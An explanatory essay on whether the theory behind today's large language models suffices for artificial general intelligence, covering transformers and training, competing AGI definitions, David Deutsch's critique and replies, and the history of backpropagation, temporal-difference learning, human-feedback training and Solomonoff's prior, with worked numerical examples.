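# Is the theory behind today's AI enough to reach artificial general intelligence?

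## What does the question mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system could draft a contract, prove a theorem and learn an unfamiliar job, whereas a chess program can only play chess. AGI was a distant idea for most of the history of AI, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes it as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

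The systems behind that change are large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Companies build the leading ones in much the same way, and researchers disagree about whether this approach can lead to AGI. Some expect it to, given more computing power and further improvements. Others think the field first needs a new kind of network, a new way of learning or a proper theory of intelligence, and a few say that no theory has brought AI closer to general intelligence since the field's first decades. The dispute is also partly about words, because "theory", "enough" and "AGI" each have several meanings. A person can consistently answer yes under one set of meanings and no under another.

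### How today's systems work

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector), passes the vectors through a network, and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a sentence, the software uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

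The network is a transformer, a design that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017 and that *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes as the dominant paradigm through early 2026. Its central operation, attention, lets each position in a text draw information from other positions. For every token the model computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value, using weights: adjustable numbers that training has set. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of that other position's value flows in:

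Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results.

In the text "the cat sat", with vectors of two numbers (d = 2), the query at "sat" might be (2, 1) and the keys of "the", "cat" and "sat" might be (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the query by each key, entry by entry, and adding the products gives scores of 1, 3 and 2. Dividing by √2 gives 0.71, 2.12 and 1.41, and softmax turns these into shares of 0.14, 0.58 and 0.28. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the result at "sat" is 0.14 × (1, 0) + 0.58 × (0, 1) + 0.28 × (1, 1) = (0.42, 0.86). More than half of the attention went to "cat", so the vector at "sat"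 now contains information about who sat. A real model uses far longer vectors and does this many times in parallel and over many layers. Between rounds of attention, a small network processes the vector at each position. When a model generates text, each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions.

The weights start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over a huge body of text and compare its predictions with the tokens that follow. The error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the text reads "the cat sat on" and the model gave "on" a probability of 0.1, the loss for that token is 2.3, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. An algorithm works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all of them slightly to reduce it. Over trillions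 of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of arithmetic, because these help it predict the next token.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt (for example, by testing a program or checking the answer to an equation), and training makes the choices that led to successful attempts more likely. This requires a way to judge solutions, but no example solutions to imitate. It has also made models much better at using a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a longer chain uses more computation on the problem, and a company can get better answers by letting the model write for longer.

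A model runs inside a harness, which assembles prompts, provides access to tools, manages memory and recovers from errors, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. The harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on one set of interactive puzzles in a standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests. Many statements about what a model can do describe the model and its harness together.

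When training ends, the model's weights stop changing, which is why Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, call current models "frozen". If a user corrects a model on Monday, the correction changes only its context window, the text it is working from. A new session on Tuesday starts without the correction unless the harness, the software that runs the model, has saved a note. The present recipe consists of pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation and tools at the time of use, and weights that stay fixed after training.

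### Three things that people call theory

The recipe itself is a body of knowledge. Engineers know which steps produce a capable model, in which order and roughly in what amounts. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold per year, meaning that a given level of performance takes about a third as much computation to reach as it did a year earlier. They attribute most of this gain to many small changes and less of it to breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. A craft can improve this way for a long time even if its practitioners have little understanding of why it works.

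An explanatory theory would explain why today's AI systems work and predict the results of a training run before it took place. Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, says that the field lacks such a theory. He told Erika Johnson, who wrote for the university, that "we do not understand why we were successful". In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that people designed these systems and that their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction, sufficiently explains their behaviour. The two men hold explanations to different standards. The training objective explains what the weights are pushed towards, but it can't be used to predict which abilities will appear at which size, or where a model will fail. Bergen is right by the stricter standard, which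 requires those predictions.

Other theories describe what intelligence is, in any machine or animal. The most developed is universal AI, the mathematics of an ideal agent that learns and acts well across all computable environments. Genewein and colleagues treat it as the endpoint of machine intelligence and call it "theoretically well understood". But it doesn't explain how to approach that ideal on a real computer, and nobody derived the transformer from it. So one researcher can say that AGI has a mature theory and another can say that it has none, and both can have the facts right.

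### Three claims that people make with "enough"

The most modest claim, about capacity, is that some transformer with some setting of its weights could do everything AGI requires. Mathematicians can prove or refute claims of this kind. A proof would not show that training finds those weights, or that enough data exists to find them.

The boldest claim is that scaling up the present recipe, with a larger model, more data and more computation, will produce AGI without any new ideas. A more moderate claim is that the recipe will reach AGI with improvements of the kind the field already makes every few years, such as the step from plain language models to models that reason at length.

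Khoja and Hiscott show how someone can think that today's theory is enough with some additions, but not with scale alone. They sort advances by size into business-as-usual engineering, "standard breakthroughs" comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024, and paradigm shifts comparable to the pretrained transformer. They think business-as-usual engineering can fix nearly all the weaknesses models had in late 2025, including those in visual reasoning, hearing and speed, and the habit of stating falsehoods with confidence. The exception is continual learning, which means lasting learning from new experience after training. They think this needs a breakthrough, though probably not a paradigm shift.

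Scale alone would not solve the problem in this example, because making a model larger does not unfreeze its weights. A longer context window postpones the trouble, but Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Definition of AGI* that it takes a lot of computation and fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest adding a small module whose weights keep adjusting with experience. The word "probably" in Khoja and Hiscott's forecast has weaker support. It rests on companies' interest and on a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that ideas close to existing ones could perhaps solve the problem, not on a working system. One could also argue that a model which rewrites its own weights every day no longer follows the present recipe, since fixed weights are part of it.

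Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, also thinks scale alone is not enough. According to R&D World (2026), he holds that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, and that predicting sequences with attention reproduces only one of them. He wants hybrid systems that combine different kinds of components. In his view, steadily improving the same design would not supply the missing parts.

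### What counts as AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues offer the most detailed definition. They count a system as AGI if it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which maps human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results. They take ten broad abilities from the theory, weight each at 10%, and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

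| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
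| Total | 27% | 57% |

These figures are a year old, and newer models would surely score higher in several rows. The memory storage row is the most informative because it stayed at zero while the total doubled.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, credits this definition with fixing its ten domains in advance, so that nobody can pass a system by selecting the domains where it does well. It also finds the definition unclear about whether performance in response to prompts is enough. Others object to how the scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage still collects nine points for speed, and he doubts that anything unable to retain new information deserves the word "general". Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They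 call their equal weights one choice among many and recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. The total depends heavily on the method: GPT-5 gets 57% when the ten weighted scores are added, but zero when the ten scores are multiplied together and the tenth root is taken.

A far more demanding definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey in which the median expert expected AGI around 2050, if it comes this century. The system must be on sale and must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. No individual human, however well educated, would pass this test. It is more lenient than Hendrycks and colleagues' definition in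 one respect, because it counts only results. A system that made up for its lack of memory with an enormous file of notes could pass, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss such workarounds as "capability contortions".

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks are at the other end, having argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that current language models already qualify. According to Johnson's summary of their comment, they first drop requirements that no individual person meets, such as perfection and mastery of every field. They also drop resemblance to the human mind. They drop the need for a body too, citing Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They still require breadth across domains, with real competence in each. They then set out tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy, and the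 next is gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. They say models have reached both. They do not require the third tier, revolutionary discovery, because few humans reach it.

Whether scale alone is enough depends on which of these definitions is used. If Chen and his co-authors are right, the present recipe was enough. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, the recipe falls short as long as the models' weights stay fixed, however large the models grow. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves the question open, because the answer depends on how reliable and how cheap the systems become across hundreds of occupations.

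### Objections to the claim that AGI is here

Marcus (2026), writing with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, gives the fullest reply to the *Nature* comment in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and his co-authors of redefining AGI, which they say has historically meant flexible competence in unfamiliar settings, as in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 measure, which rates an agent by how well it achieves goals across a wide range of environments. High scores on known tests, they argue, do not establish such competence. They also argue that quite different processes can produce the same output, citing a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin, the people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the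 models tended to give confident verdicts even when the input flagged the uncertainty.

That difference is real and would matter to anyone who relied on the verdicts. Some of their other evidence is out of date. Their studies of workplace automation date from 2023, before any reasoning model existed. They also played down proofs that language models had found for open problems in mathematics, partly because some such problems had stayed open through obscurity. That argument doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of it that he had produced with Claude. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had completed a series of independent technical checks by 27 November and that all the main ones succeeded, though the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet recognised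 the problem as solved. Even if the proof stands, it shows depth in mathematics and doesn't answer their complaint about breadth.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, criticizes the *Nature* comment for slipping from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". The difference matters because a ten-year-old has general intelligence, but companies are spending billions to build something more capable than a ten-year-old.

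*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the argument to functionalism, the view that what a system does settles whether it has a mind. Vannacci attacks the same view in his letter. He writes that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we know the mechanism behind language models. He would accept AGI only on evidence that the known mechanism cannot fully account for a system's behaviour. No engineered system could meet this standard, however capable, because a machine's behaviour always results from its mechanism. His argument may be a fair point about the word "intelligence", but it does not help predict what the present approach to AI will be able to do.

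Memory is the harder problem for Chen and his co-authors because, although they ask no more of machines than of individual people, nearly everyone can remember next week what they learned today. They could answer that people with severe amnesia are still intelligent. That may satisfy someone who wants to know whether a system can think through a problem, but probably not someone who wants to know whether it can hold down a job.

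### Newer announcements

Since then the announcements have multiplied, mostly with looser definitions or none. In spring 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had been achieved. R&D World noted that he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. At about the same time Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, considered himself "70 to 80% there". When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", but *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he also described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and AGI Society observes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

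Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) applies a definition that the consultancy had published 13 months earlier, so the definition was not changed afterwards to fit the result. It requires only that a system be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which most researchers would call narrow AI. In November Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, tried out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 against a stricter standard, which requires a system to equal the majority of human experts in most kinds of mental work that people do on a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he concluded that the model "almost" met this standard. It did expert work in some areas and fell well behind people in others.

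On 22 November, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence, a level beyond AGI, had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that his post identified no model and offered no specific evidence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself in all conditions despite billions of hours of training data. The definitions used by Hendrycks and colleagues and by the Forecasting Research Institute exclude physical skills such as driving. LeCun's comparison is still relevant to them because it concerns how much experience a learner needs, which also matters for office work.

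## Has any theory moved AI toward general intelligence since the field began?

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, wrote in 2012 that the field of AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been. His essay, "Creative Blocks", was written for the magazine Aeon, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries an abridged version. His view is unusual even among people who deny that AGI has arrived, who usually assume that AI has been getting closer to it.

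Deutsch accepts that AI programs have improved enormously, but he thinks general intelligence is one particular ability and that nobody can yet explain how it works. He also thinks a program without this ability gets no closer to it by improving at other things. If he is right, we can't judge how far away AGI is from sixty years of better chess programs, translators and chatbots.

### Deutsch's argument

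The first premise is that a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Turing described such a machine in 1936, and in the 1980s Deutsch proved a quantum version of the result, which he takes to cover whatever any physical object can compute. A brain is a physical object, so some program on an ordinary computer could do what a brain does. Deutsch defends this step in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, where Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, replies that the proof doesn't help engineers find the program. Deutsch agrees, and says we lack the knowledge needed to write it.

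His second premise comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses, not by extracting them from observations. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) describes someone watching another person cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. To learn from this, the observer has to guess that the other person wants to make a fire, because that purpose isn't visible in the movements. In "Creative Blocks", Deutsch recalls that for thousands of days he saw only calendar years that began with 19, yet he wasn't surprised when one began with 20, because he understood how people number years.

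The calendar example defeats only a very crude learner. A program that had seen other numbers roll over from 99 to 100 would have learned from that data to expect the change. Deutsch has a better point about where explanations come from. A language model's training text contains centuries of people's explanations, so a model that explains the calendar perfectly may still be unable to produce one that nobody has written down.

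The third premise is that people must be able to explain an ability before they can program it. A programmer who writes a temperature converter can say in advance which output is right for each input. Nobody can do this for new explanations of dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies, because anyone who could list the acceptable explanations would already have created them. *Creative blocks*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the essay's conclusion that this ability "cannot be specified" in the way that other attributes of programs can. A computer could generate guesses at random and test each against the data, but there are far too many possible guesses, and the hard part is finding the promising ones.

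Deutsch thinks that progress in AI leads away from AGI. He argues that every improvement in chess programs since 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to moves that are likely to win. An AGI, by contrast, would have to be able to decide in the middle of a game to play for an interesting position, or to give up chess and invent another game. So he thinks AGI researchers will have to abandon the standard technique of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

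He thinks a single idea might be enough. Humans have the ability and apes do not, so he reasons that the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA must contain the information for it. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the human additions may work only with a great deal of machinery that chimpanzees also have, and an engineer would have to build that too.

A larger problem with the third premise is that evolution produced human minds without any theory of them. Deutsch discusses whether programmers could repeat the process in a simulation. In 2012 he objected that an evolutionary program would need a judge able to recognise thinking, and that nobody can automate such a judge without already having an AGI. But natural selection produced thinking without such a judge, by favouring whatever survived and reproduced. In the 2019 essay he relies more on the moral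 objection that the experiment would cause vast suffering. That may be a good reason not to run it, but it does not show that an explanation has to come first.

### Earlier versions of the complaint

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, similarly called AI "brain-dead since the 1970s" in a 2003 speech at Boston University, according to Wired. He complained that students were wasting years soldering small robots, and that no computer had common sense or could look around a room and describe it. He singled out Douglas Lenat's Cyc project for praise. Its staff entered everyday facts into a database by hand.

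Later developments count against Minsky's version. Today's models can describe a room from a photograph, a skill they learned from data without a database like Lenat's. The method descends from neural networks with several layers, and Minsky had helped to discourage work on those. In *Perceptrons* (1969), he and Seymour Papert proved strict limits on networks with a single layer of adjustable weights and said they intuitively judged that extending the design to more layers would be "sterile".

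Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, criticized the way researchers measure progress. His *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) drew on the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had warned in the 1960s against assuming that an early success will lead to the final goal. Dreyfus wrote that someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing. He went further than Deutsch by doubting that AGI was possible at all.

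His warning is logically sound, since a rising test score does not show what a method can do beyond the test. But it also applies to pessimists, who cannot conclude from a method's progress so far that it will stop short of the goal. The argument gives no way to tell in advance which obstacles will stop a method. The obstacles Dreyfus proposed included the everyday background knowledge that people use to judge what is relevant, and language models now handle a good deal of that in text.

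### What Deutsch has said since language models arrived

The success of chatbots has not changed Deutsch's mind. According to the transcript of a September 2025 podcast by the software company Sana, *David Deutsch*, he said that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast and were going in a great direction, but that it was "almost the opposite" of the AGI direction. Asked what would count as a sign of AGI, he said he would look for a book or paper rather than a machine. It would explain what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property would have it. He saw no such theory and found this frustrating.

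Later that month Deutsch discussed the question with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity* quotes Altman's proposed test, in which a future GPT-8 would have to work out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century, and tell the story of how it did so. Deutsch accepted the test. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he would require the story to include why the system chose that problem, because he thinks human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations.

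This is consistent with his statement on the podcast. He wrote in 2019 that people would probably know an AGI when they saw one, but that being able to recognise success would not help them achieve it. He would take a theory as a sign that AGI was on its way, and a machine with a convincing story as a sign that it had arrived. Recent proofs by language models do not pass Altman's test, because they answer questions that mathematicians had already chosen.

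Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses a similar standard but draws a different conclusion. Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that he looks for "true creativity", which includes formulating the right scientific questions as well as solving a conjecture. He thinks current systems lack it but can gain it if they are improved. He expects AGI in five to eight years, after work on long-term planning, continual learning and the uneven abilities of today's models.

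Critics also cite an admission by Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying that the systems under discussion are ones "that we don't know how to build". The remark is good evidence against the claim that AGI is routine engineering. It gives less support to Deutsch, since inventors often still don't know how to build something shortly before they succeed.

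### The replies of Goertzel and Sutton

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, answered Deutsch within weeks in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2012). He agreed that universality makes AGI possible but blamed the delay on weak computers, little funding for work on general intelligence, and what he called the integration bottleneck. He thought that a mind depends on structures that appear only when many components, such as memory, perception and planning, work together. If he was right, a half-finished AGI might do nothing impressive, so a lack of visible results would not prove that the field had made no progress.

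Goertzel was right about hardware and money, since the systems that changed expectations used more computation than any research group could have bought in 2012. His account of integration has held up less well. His own OpenCog project tried to combine many specialised algorithms, but the breadth of today's models came mostly from training one kind of network on a great deal of data. Researchers can use his point about half-finished systems to answer the charge that their project has failed, but they could use it equally well if the project were hopeless.

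Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, gave a more radical answer in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), though he was not replying to Deutsch. He argued that over 70 years of AI, general methods that use growing computing power had far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how masters think. In speech recognition, statistical models overtook systems that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and a similar shift occurred in computer vision. Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling cost of computation and named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as more computation becomes available.

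If the lesson is correct, a theory of what minds contain may be unnecessary and even harmful. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build only the methods that can find and capture this complexity. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected a few days later in *A Better Lesson* that these methods still depend on human ingenuity, only in a different place. The networks that transformed image recognition owe much of their success to a feature, designed by people, that lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks is right that every successful method contains human ideas, but Sutton's comparison still holds for detailed theories of how experts think, which repeatedly lost to more general methods.

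Sutton and Deutsch agree more than their conclusions suggest. Sutton ended his essay by asking for machines that can discover as people do, rather than ones that contain what people have discovered. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models fall short of this because they learn to imitate what people say, not from the consequences of their own actions. But Sutton looks for the answer in a general method of learning, which researchers can develop and test gradually, while Deutsch expects it from philosophy.

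### Five advances and the theory behind them

The history of the methods inside today's systems shows what theory has contributed. The oldest of these methods, backpropagation, traces a network's error back from the output to its weights. Suppose a network has two weights and multiplies its input by 2, then by 3. An input of 1 gives 6. If the right answer is 5, the output is too high by 1. The second weight multiplies a signal of 2, so raising that weight slightly raises the output by twice that amount. The first weight's effect is multiplied by the second weight, so raising the first slightly raises the output by three times that amount. A small step of 0.05 lowers the weights to 1.85 and 2.9, and the output to about 5.37.

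Backpropagation, the

 method used to train neural networks, relies on the chain rule of calculus, which is centuries old. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the efficient backward calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos described how to use such a method for learning in his 1974 doctoral thesis. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986, when they showed that networks trained this way develop useful internal features that nobody had programmed. Part of the theory therefore preceded the working system. The chain rule shows which small change reduces a network's error, but it doesn't guarantee that many small changes will lead to a good network. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams acknowledged that training could get stuck, though they reported that in their experience it rarely did.

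Temporal-difference learning is the best case for theory. Sutton set it out in 1988, drawing on psychological models of how animals learn and on a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had described in 1959. The learner improves a prediction by comparing it with its own later prediction, without waiting for the final outcome:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the predicted future reward from situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, and r is any reward received between the two. γ (between 0 and 1) sets how much weight later rewards get, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a backgammon program estimates its chance of winning at 60% and, one move later, at 70%. If there has been no reward yet, γ is 1 and α is 0.1, the program raises its estimate for the first position to 61%.

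Sutton proved that a simple form of the method settles on correct predictions. A few years later Gerald Tesauro of IBM used the method in TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the best human players. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague found that the formula also matched the firing of dopamine cells in monkeys' brains. A theory of learning thus led to a strong program and then explained something about animals, which is difficult to reconcile with "no progress whatever". However, the program again worked better than the theory guaranteed. Sutton's proof did not cover the kind of nonlinear neural network that Tesauro used, and John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy later constructed a case in which the method fails with a nonlinear system.

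The transformer began with hardly any theory. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had introduced attention in 2014 to help translation programs that read a sentence one word at a time. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues removed the word-by-word processing and relied on attention, so that a computer could process all the words of a training sentence at once. They gave sensible engineering reasons for this, above all speed, and tested the design on translation. They did not predict that it would write programs or pass law exams. They justified even the division by √d in their formula with something they said they "suspect" about large scores. Mathematical work on what transformers can and cannot compute came later.

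Training on human feedback addressed the kind of problem that Deutsch had raised, how to train a program when nobody can write down what counts as success. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They trained a second network to give each clip a score that would account for the choices, and then trained the robot to earn high scores. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip. The mathematics came from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952:

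P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the scores of A and B. If a is 2 and b is 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. OpenAI applied the method to language models. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Here too the theory came first, but it was a theory of how people choose between options, not of how anything thinks. Deutsch could fairly say that the intelligence in the procedure belongs to the human judges. But the method weakens his claim about specification, because a program can be trained to produce good answers without anyone defining them in advance, as long as people can recognise them.

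The most recent advance is reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached the public in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method in January 2025. It compares the reward for each attempt at a problem with the average for a group of attempts. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempt scores 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. An experimental model, R1-Zero, had no worked solutions to imitate during this training, yet its accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its chains of thought also grew longer, although it was not instructed to lengthen them.

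Williams had worked out the mathematics of this kind of training by 1992. DeepSeek's new discovery, made by experiment, was that it works well on a large pretrained model, which already solves enough problems by chance to give the rewards successes to reinforce. The procedure also resembles what Deutsch recommends. In "Creative Blocks" he quotes Popper's description of discovery as "trial and the elimination of error", which is roughly what a model does when it makes many attempts and discards the failures. The remaining difference is that DeepSeek's engineers chose the problems and the test of success, while Deutsch thinks a real thinker must be able to revise both.

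### Is machine learning alchemy?

In December 2017, researchers quarreled publicly over the gap between their methods and their explanations of why those methods worked. Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, the field's largest conference, for a ten-year-old paper he had written with Benjamin Recht. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy, dyes and glass, he said, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was acceptable for photo-sharing but not for systems that govern health care or influence public debate. He asked for simple experiments and theorems to explain why techniques work.

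Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI laboratory, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that engineers have usually built things first and understood them later, as when the telescope preceded the theory of optics and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He added that researchers had once insisted so much on theory that they abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked.

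We can judge the dispute using one of Rahimi's examples, batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training to keep their average and spread steady. Its inventors, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, said in 2015 that it works by stopping the inputs to each layer from shifting as earlier layers change. Rahimi complained that the field repeated this explanation without evidence. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested it by adding random shifts after the rescaling step, and the networks still trained about as well as without them. The accepted explanation was therefore wrong, as Rahimi had feared, although the technique was still useful, as LeCun would have expected.

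LeCun's history is selective. He also listed the computer as an invention that preceded its science, but Turing had described the universal machine before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer. Nuclear power is an even clearer exception, since engineers could not have built a reactor before physicists understood the nucleus. In his conversation with Pinker, Deutsch points out that nobody in 1900 who was asked how to generate more electricity would have named the properties of uranium. Inventions have come both before and after the science behind them, so we can't tell from history which order AGI will follow.

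Dreyfus had already compared AI to alchemy in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He meant that AI researchers could not reach their goal with the methods they were using, whereas Rahimi meant that researchers did not understand the methods that were working. AGI could therefore still be close even if Rahimi's criticism is entirely correct.

### Which kind of theory is missing

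The claim holds if "theory" means an account of general intelligence that a programmer could work from. None of the five advances came from such an account. Deutsch hopes to read a paper that gives one, but no such paper exists. Universal AI comes nearest, though it does not specify what a programmer should build.

Theory has moved AI toward general intelligence, if "theory" means knowledge of how a machine can learn. Turing suggested in 1950 that programmers might educate a machine like a child, but he had no efficient way to calculate how much each of millions of weights contributed to an error, or to learn from a prediction before the outcome was known. Researchers worked out methods for both on paper before they built the systems that made those methods famous. Other parts of today's AI came from trial and error, which also produces knowledge, even if that knowledge is not an explanation.

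Deutsch can reply that none of this is progress toward AGI, but that reply depends on two of his beliefs. The first is that generality is all or nothing. Under a definition that adds up separate abilities, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, AI has moved much closer to AGI. The second is that people must explain general intelligence before they can build it. Evolution is already one counterexample, since it produced general intelligence without a theory, and Deutsch has agreed to a test that could produce another. If a language model trained on ordinary objectives worked out quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem, AGI would exist before anyone had written the theory.

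## What theory exists of general intelligence and of deep learning?

Universal AI and deep learning theory are two bodies of mathematics that each cover part of what Deutsch wants explained. Universal AI describes an ideal agent, ignoring how much computation it would need. Deep learning theory tries to explain why deep learning works in the networks that companies train. Some researchers think a language model is a rough, practical version of the ideal agent. If they are right, today's methods have more theoretical support than their history of trial and error suggests.

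### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a general method of prediction that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. For example, the sequence 0101010101 could come from a short program that prints 01 forever, or from a slightly longer one that prints 01 five times and then only 1s. Both programs fit the data so far, but the first would print 0 next and the second would print 1.

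Solomonoff's rule is to trust shorter programs more. A program that is L bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power of −L. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, write the resulting formula, known as Solomonoff's prior, in this way:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

A program's weight is the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/2^10, or 1 in 1,024. M(x) is the probability that a program chosen this way prints something that begins with x.

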